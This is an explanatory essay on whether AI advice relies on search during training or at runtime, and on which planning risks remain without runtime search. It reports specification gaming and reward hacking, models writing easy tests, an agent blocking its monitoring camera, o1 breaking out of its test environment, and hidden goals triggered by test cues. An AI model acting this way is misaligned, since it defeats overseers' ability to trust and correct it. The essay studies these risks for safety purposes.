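Language models also learn from searches that people did. When the owner of a failing café compared six suggestions on a forum, she was generating and evaluating candidates, and the thread records which one she chose. People write for many purposes, so the searches behind a model's training text optimized for thousands of different things, such as making a profit, looking clever or selling a course on retail. One contributor to the online discussion *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* argues that a large enough model becomes agentic by learning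 to imitate the agents who wrote its data. The same model trained on randomly generated text would not become agentic in this way.

Some of what people write down comes from a search that nobody did on purpose. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes systems in which a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, trains and constrains faster methods that may be misguided. A shopkeeper may keep three months' rent in the bank because everyone in the trade does, and perhaps everyone does because the shops that didn't went out of business. A model that repeats this advice would then be passing on a result of those closures, even if no retailer ever compared two plans.

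Finally, the search can happen outside the system. The owner can try the model's plan for a month, report what happened and ask again. The model proposes candidates, and the owner tests them in her shop and keeps whatever works. Even a lookup table with several entries for her question could supply the candidates.

However, her search is expensive. Selection can discard a bad candidate with little loss, but she has to live with each plan while she tests it. Demski's example is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which a player learns which machine pays best only by putting money into them. If 5 per cent of the model's plans would save the shop and each attempt is independent, she should expect to need 20 attempts. If each attempt takes a month and the shop loses $1,000 a month, that is $20,000 and nearly two years, assuming none of the failed plans makes things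 worse.

Her results can also help other people. If ten thousand owners report back and the company trains its next model on their reports, the next owner may get the answer at once, because the earlier owners already searched for it in their own shops.

### Selection is not planning about the present case

One possible objection is that this stretches the word "search" too far. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions of an outcome from behaviour selected because it tends to produce that outcome. Both look like skill at getting results from the outside, but only the first involves anyone considering the situation at hand.

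Evolutionary psychologists commonly say that organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations, not maximizing fitness. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, argue this on the grounds that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". Human taste buds are the usual example. If they maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Instead, taste buds still respond to sugar and fat as they did when both were scarce.

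Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has made a related argument that reward is not the optimization target in reinforcement learning. Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it. This strengthens a policy's useful habits, but the policy doesn't necessarily represent reward or choose actions to get it. Similarly, a model trained on profitable advice might just have learned to recommend lower rents to shops that complain about rent.

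*When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* gives a simple example. A network with no input must choose the left or right arm of a slot machine. Only the left arm pays, so reinforcement learning trains the network to choose left. Training then stops, and someone swaps the arms. The network goes on choosing left forever, because all the optimization took place before the swap, when the left arm still paid.

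A policy produced by selection can still plan. For example, a recurrent network can be trained on slot machines whose better arm sometimes switches, with its history of rewards as input. After a switch, the trained network picks the wrong arm perhaps five times and then changes over, although its parameters are frozen. Training has selected a policy that works out what is happening in the present case. Evolution did something similar when it produced people, who certainly plan.

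But this reply shows only that selection *can* produce a planner. The contributor who gives the example adds that one could later replace the recurrent network with a single line of code that sums recent rewards and changes arms when the total is too low. That line adapts to a switch without comparing the two arms' predicted results. So a policy can respond sensibly to the present case without planning about it, if its designers anticipated that kind of change or its training covered it.

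The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers the runtime reading directly from the origin reading. Search in training is evidence of how a good answer came about, but learning whether the system is also searching now requires examining the system. Selected answers can still be good even if the objection holds. Her shop may be new, but if its troubles have the same structure as those of a thousand earlier shops, a policy that worked for them will probably work for hers, even though the search that found it never involved her shop.

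*Consequentialism Is in the Stars Not Ourselves* argues that no system could compute the best action by a single objective across the whole real world, yet evolution optimizes for reproductive success across that same range. A plausible explanation is that evolution never has to predict outcomes, because organisms actually live or die. Gradient descent lacks this advantage when raters score advice by reading it, because nobody has tried the plans.

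### Who supplies the objective

Karnofsky's loop takes its goal as an input. If the owner wants to keep all her staff instead of maximizing profit, she only has to change the utility function $U$, and the next answer serves the new goal. In practice this flexibility is limited, since a value network trained to predict wins is of little use for another goal.

A plain policy takes a situation and returns an action. The training loss specified its goal, and the policy contains only the effects of that training, so its owner has no way to tell it that her goal has changed.

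A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal $g$ as well as the situation $s$. Its trainers choose parameters that do well on average over both:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s,g),\, s,\, g)\big].$$

This amortizes over goals just as an ordinary policy amortizes over situations. The data can be surprisingly easy to get, because a failed attempt at one goal may be a good example for another. A shop that tried to raise its profits but doubled its customers instead is an example of how to double customers.

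Such a policy can change its behaviour as soon as the goal changes, without retraining or search. Another comment in *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* gives three conditions for this. The system must have encountered behaviour that achieves the goal, its input or internal state must include the current goal, and it must generalize well enough to apply what it learned. A rat that met these conditions would stop pressing the lever when it no longer wanted the pellets, even if it never thought about what pressing would lead to.

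Language models meet the second condition because the question contains the goal. The same model can advise one owner who wants profit and another who wants shorter hours. A system doesn't have to be a planner to be this flexible, because goal-conditioned policies also take the goal as an input. The old argument that it must be a planner was based on planners being the only known design that did so.

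The other two conditions determine how much of a planner's generality this restores. Suppose an owner might care about ten things, such as profit, staff, opening hours and the neighbors' good opinion, and can treat each as unimportant, important or essential. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ goals. A policy trained on 1,000 of them has seen fewer than 2 per cent. It may manage most of the rest, because they combine familiar parts, but new combinations are often harder than their parts. A goal that isn't a combination of familiar parts is harder still, as the chess network's last place at Horde suggests.

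Explicit search needs somebody to supply the new scoring rule and a predictor that is accurate for unusual plans, so it doesn't automatically do better. With both, a planner can use more computation on an unfamiliar goal, while a goal-conditioned policy gives whatever answer its training led to.

The goal the user names also differs from the one that training rewarded. When the owner changes $U$ in Karnofsky's loop, the loop chooses a plan by her new goal, but when she types a new goal into a language model, she changes only the input. The score used in training determined what counted as a good answer to that input, and for advice that score is mostly rater approval. If the raters were good judges of plans for raising profit and poor judges of plans for keeping staff, the model will give her better advice about profit than about staff, and it may sound equally sure of both.

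A goal-conditioned policy can serve many objectives, including ones its trainers never listed, but not every objective. For common goals like profit, the shop owner may not notice the difference between such a policy and a planner. She might instead want to close the shop within a year without any of her staff losing a month's pay. Few people have written about that goal, and raters have rarely had to judge answers about it, so a planner with a good model of her shop would have a real advantage.

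## Which risks of planning remain without runtime search

Whether advice requires planning matters mostly because planners seem dangerous. A planner might find a plan nobody foresaw, exploit mistakes in how it scores plans, do more damage with more computing power, or gather money and influence because these help with almost any goal. If the shop owner's adviser answers without searching, some of these dangers shrink, but others remain because a search during training is enough to cause them.

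### Plans nobody foresaw

A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle recommends asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes his opponent knows about an affair and loses on purpose. A search over everything a person could say or do might find this plan the first time anyone asked. Leela's policy network could not, because it outputs only chess moves. A language model could write the question about Madrid, but a pure imitator would suggest blackmail only about as often as people do.

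Training can also produce plans nobody foresaw. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. It maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. A policy can repeat a trick like this without searching at runtime, because it learned the trick during training.

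When amortization moves the search into training, developers have a chance to notice the odd plan before they release the system, whereas with runtime search the shop owner may be the first to see it. To catch the plan, however, developers have to test the policy on cases where the trick shows up, and the policy can still generalize strangely to untested cases.

### Errors in the evaluation

Carey also trained three programs on scores that only roughly matched what he wanted. A car that earned points for being further to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. A hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. None of these programs looked ahead during play, so exploiting a bad score doesn't require runtime search.

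Removing the search changes which scoring errors matter. A search can exploit any mistake in the score for the case it is working on, even a mistake that affects only one shop. A policy learns to exploit mistakes that came up often enough in training to earn it rewards. If the scoring rule values unsold toys at their full price, and thousands of the training shops have unsold toys, the policy will learn to recommend buying more stock. If the rule is wrong only when a shop's landlord is also its supplier, a search might well find the error, but the policy probably won't.

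### Sampling from plans that people would propose

Wentworth thinks most working plans are unfriendly to human values because those values take a lot of information to specify, while seeking power is a fairly simple strategy. His claim is about all possible plans, but a model that imitates people draws on the plans people would propose, and very few people would propose saving a toy shop by burning it down.

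That is a good reply for ordinary goals, but the risk depends on the share of harmful plans among the ones that work. Suppose that 5 per cent of the plans people propose for failing shops would work harmlessly and 0.005 per cent would work by doing serious harm. About one working plan in a thousand would then be harmful. For curing cancer, suppose that one proposal in a trillion would work harmlessly and 100 in a trillion would work by doing serious harm. About 99 per cent of the working plans would then be harmful, even though people proposed them all. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for cancer. Wentworth could therefore be right about hard goals even if the adviser only imitates people.

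#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out how much danger selection can add. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, describes a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

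The top fraction has a total probability of $q$ under $D$, so picking only from that fraction makes each action in it up to $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If one in 100,000 consultants' plans would do $1 million in damage and the rest none, the expected harm is $10 from following a random plan and at most $1,000 from following the quantilizer's. A maximizer has no such limit. If the damaging plan scores highest, the maximizer chooses it every time, and the expected harm is $1 million.

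The same limit applies to good plans. If one proposal in a trillion would cure cancer, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will pick such a proposal at most once in ten billion tries on average. For the hardest goals, the quantilizer is therefore safe mainly because it is unlikely to achieve them, unless someone supplies a base distribution in which good plans are more common.

#### Comparison with best-of-*n*

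Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit on expected harm. The chosen answer is one of the $n$ samples, so its harm can't exceed their total harm, which averages $n$ times the base distribution's expected harm. Best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

The next table compares them when one plan in 100,000 is harmful and, in the worst case, the scorer ranks every harmful plan at the top. The average scores are in standard deviations above the base distribution's average and assume that scores are normally distributed.

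| Method | Limit on the increase in expected harm | Average score | Worst-case chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | None added | 0 | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 100 times | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 times | 3.9 | 9.5% |
| Best of 1 million | 1 million times | 4.9 | More than 99.9% |

The quantilizer gets a slightly better score than best of 100 for the same limit on harm, because 37 per cent of the time none of the 100 samples is in the top 1 per cent. Taylor showed that no other method does better under this kind of limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant of best-of-*n* that chooses the number of samples at random. The paper's formula implies that this variant also makes any answer at most 100 times as likely when it draws 100 samples on average.

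### Harm that grows with computation

Each extra sample tends to improve the best score by less. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the best of $n$ normally distributed scores is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 samples to a million raises this bound from 3.0 to 5.3, but it raises the upper bound on harm by a factor of 10,000. If the scorer is wrong about rare plans, adding computation to get slightly better advice could make disaster almost certain.

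This danger depends on runtime search more than the others do, because a policy that answers in one pass has no sample count to increase. Its developers can still train it more, but Millidge argues in the Conjecture essay that this could make an amortized system safer. If harmful answers are rare in the data, a model that matches the data more closely will give fewer of them, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly.

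His argument applies to training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples. Training on scores is different because more training can produce higher-scoring answers that were never in the data, including answers that exploit the scorer.

These problems may also be hard to foresee. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways this happens and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the worst case in the table, a tester who tried best of 100 a few hundred times would probably see no harmful plan, although best of a million would produce one nearly every time.

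### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

A quantilizer's safety depends on how safe its base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The essay then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A distribution built from online business advice would include tax fraud and pyramid schemes, and nobody has measured how common these are among high-scoring proposals.

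Repeated decisions weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three bad steps in a row, and people independently take each step one time in 1,000. The disaster then happens once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that handles each step separately could take each bad step as often as one time in 10, so the disaster could happen as often as once in 1,000 attempts, a million ($100^3$) times the original rate. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication is one way that could happen.

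The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the score are mostly harms. Suppose half of all shop plans do $50,000 of unmeasured good to the neighborhood and half do $50,000 of unmeasured harm. The average unmeasured effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful plans are the more profitable half, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ will choose only harmful plans. Carey proved that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

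Carey built quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. The networks were amortized policies, since he ranked the demonstrations before training. On all three tasks in his experiments, they performed better by the true measure than the programs that maximized the faulty score.

The comparison with ordinary imitation was less encouraging. For the hopping robot, imitating the top 1 per cent of demonstrations was substantially better than imitating all of them, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey had only 380 pinball games, so the top 1 per cent was about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

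### Seeking money and influence

Money and influence are useful for most goals, so a planner might seek them whatever its goal is. A policy can learn the same behaviour without working out why it is useful, either because training rewarded it or because the people it imitates seek money and influence.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that a system can tend to seek power even if it doesn't choose the best option, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choices. Suppose a shop has ten possible futures, and nine of them require it to stay in business. If goals rank the ten futures in random order, then for 90 per cent of goals the best future requires staying in business. A quantilizer that picks at random between the top two futures will also keep the shop in business 90 per cent of the time, averaged across goals. A goal-conditioned policy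 can show the same pattern, since people redirect it whenever they type in a new goal.

This doesn't show that a trained system will seek power, because training doesn't choose goals at random. The example also starts with all ten futures equally likely. According to MIRI's announcement, a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution.

Search makes the biggest difference when someone resists. If the owner refuses to give a planner access to the shop's bank account, the planner can look for another way to get the money. A policy that has only learned to ask for access may ask again, but it will try another route only if its training prepared it for a refusal. But the policy may also keep asking when access would no longer help it, as the overtrained rat kept pressing the lever.

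### Objectives and influence that training builds in

Two risks of planning are almost as great without runtime search. One is that training may build in an objective nobody wanted, such as winning raters' approval. A policy can serve this objective in every answer without ever representing it or using it to compare plans.

Hiding an objective is harder without search. A common worry about advanced AI is that a system will plan to behave well until its developers release it, and then do something else. A policy that doesn't plan could still behave differently in tests and in ordinary use by reacting to some cue, but only if training rewarded the difference or produced it by accident. This is somewhat reassuring for a system that answers in one pass, but much less so for a model that reasons at length or has learned to search internally. Millidge mentions the possibility that an optimizer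 could form across many passes by hiding information in the text it writes for later passes to use.

The other danger comes from training on what happens after people take the advice. Suppose a company rewards its model whenever an owner reports that she met her target. The model can earn more reward by giving better advice or by encouraging owners to set easy targets. Gwern, drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists similar problems with oracles, which might manipulate users into asking easy questions or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict. A policy can learn to encourage easy targets without predicting the owner's reaction, because training only has to reinforce the sentences that tended to come before good reports.

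Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") as a remedy for part of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for rewards that arrive later. If the model persuades the owner in January to change her accounting so that profits look higher in June, the June reward reinforces the January advice. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The accounting advice then gets credit only if the overseer approves of it in January.

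In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its programs could pass them without being correct. MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect it. It also worked in an experiment where the model could pass hidden information from one step to the next, and in a simple grid world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it.

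MONA limits the search that training does over several steps, so it can help even if the finished policy never searches. It doesn't stop a model from exploiting the score within a single step, for example by writing one very persuasive answer. It also misses any good strategy whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognize as useful.

### Adding the search back

People can easily add search to a policy that doesn't search. A short program can sample a hundred plans from the policy and keep the best, or it can get one step from the policy, carry it out and report the result before requesting the next. Adding search to Leela's unchanged policy network raised its rating by 566 points. Any safety that comes from the absence of search therefore depends on how people use the policy.

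Gwern argues that people will have strong reasons to build such systems. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, improving the AI can never make the process more than twice as fast. Suppose a model takes one minute to write the shop's new price list and the owner takes an hour to check it. Letting the model change the prices by itself makes the process 61 times as fast. Another reason is that the person may stop improving the decisions. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments where humans worked with computers, by about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the humans on the other team.

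His second argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose which data to learn from, run experiments and spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem. This argument is convincing about the best possible agent, but it doesn't show that an agent is worth its extra cost or risk for every job. A language model that has already learned from millions of people's experiments may advise the owner well enough without running any of its own.

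A plan can also call for an AI agent to carry it out. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan will make good use of everything the asker has, including the AI. If the owner asks how to save her shop, the answer may be to let the AI run it. MIRI's announcement says that a quantilizer would avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. That protection weakens as delegation becomes ordinary, and by 2026 plenty of human consultants would suggest handing a job to an AI agent.

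For complicated tasks, it may be impossible to write the whole plan in advance. Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observed that a plan for a long series of experiments would have to cover every possible result. An oracle could instead recommend running some other reasoning system, which people would then have to make safe. Or it could ask the user to keep coming back with observations, but then the oracle is choosing every action, and calling it an oracle doesn't make it safer. The commenter allowed that curing cancer might not require either approach, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

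In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve argued that competition was a reason to stop at oracles. He thought society would eventually have to agree not to build some kind of powerful AI, and that a rule allowing a system only to put pixels on a screen would be easier to check than a rule limiting an agent's impact. He also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would take some technical work, though he wasn't sure how much. In 2022 he added that the post did not reflect his current thinking. For language models, the conversion has turned out to take little work, since a program that repeatedly asks for the next step can be very short. One commenter replied that people could remain "technically in the loop" without making much difference, which seems likely if the owner approves every price list without reading it.

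*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes that language models which only answer questions could make events move faster once dangerous agents arrive, because the planning ability will already exist. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 reasons at length before it acts, so its behavior is weak evidence about policies that answer at once.

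### Answering questions without agency

Some researchers want to keep powerful AI non-agentic by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*. One part forms theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is supposed to explain the world without trying to please anyone or cause any particular outcome. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea.

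Scientist AI mainly answers descriptive questions. The shop owner could ask how likely a 10 per cent price rise is to restore her profits, and the answer would take into account several theories about why customers leave. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these probabilities, which would make the system amortized in the term's original sense. More computation should then improve its estimates rather than produce more extreme plans.

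To decide what to do, the owner might ask about a thousand plans and follow the one the system predicts is most likely to succeed. She would then be doing a best-of-1,000 search using the system's predictions. The worst-case arithmetic for best-of-*n* would apply to her too, because the plan she chooses may be the one the system is most wrong about. An accurate estimate of uncertainty would help, since she could reject plans for which the theories give different predictions.

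The proposal also uses Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This works well against an agent that proposes harmful actions only occasionally. But if the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. The guardrail therefore has to limit how often the agent can try again, or learn from the attempts it blocks.

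The system must also have no goals of its own. A commenter on Steve's post wrote that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent, and that this seems as hard as the other problems. His claim was about the state of the art at the time, but research on learned search gives the worry some support. Training a network only to answer questions well doesn't guarantee that it answers them without planning.

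### Where the danger begins

When Ngo challenged Wentworth's argument in 2022 by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, he listed nine:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

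He said the argument clearly fails for chess and very likely for the poem, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same form each time, he wanted to know what determines whether it holds for the tasks in between.

Several commenters answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a large company is hard and involves other people at every step. One added that it's a small step from outwitting competitors to outwitting humans in general. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave him a number.

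Another commenter's answer fits the evidence on search better. He argued that chess programs are safe because their designers can limit them to chess moves and state the goal exactly, and that other tasks are safe if people can check a plan without carrying it out. By this standard, search is fairly safe when the evaluation is correct and the possible outputs can't do much harm. The shop owner's problem meets neither condition, although the damage she could do is small.

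In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. This supports Ngo's guess about the third task, since it shows that an AI can solve the problem without a disaster. It also counts against the belief that every system capable of such mathematics must be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky was not committed to that belief, because he had told Ngo in 2021 that his view didn't rule out a fairly shallow system proving a famous conjecture by learning a huge number of patterns through self-play.

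The proof doesn't show how hard a task must be before it becomes dangerous. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so a system can try millions of approaches and people can discard the failures at little risk. Nobody can check a cancer treatment that way, because the final test is on patients. The proof also doesn't show that a policy can produce such a proof without search, since AI systems that solve open problems work at length before they answer.

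It bears on Ngo's explanation that an AI may be much better at science, compared with people, than at taking over the world. He illustrated this by asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because evolution shaped them for survival and cooperation long before anyone did mathematics. AI has now acquired these abilities in the opposite order, though we can't infer from this how long the gap between them will last.
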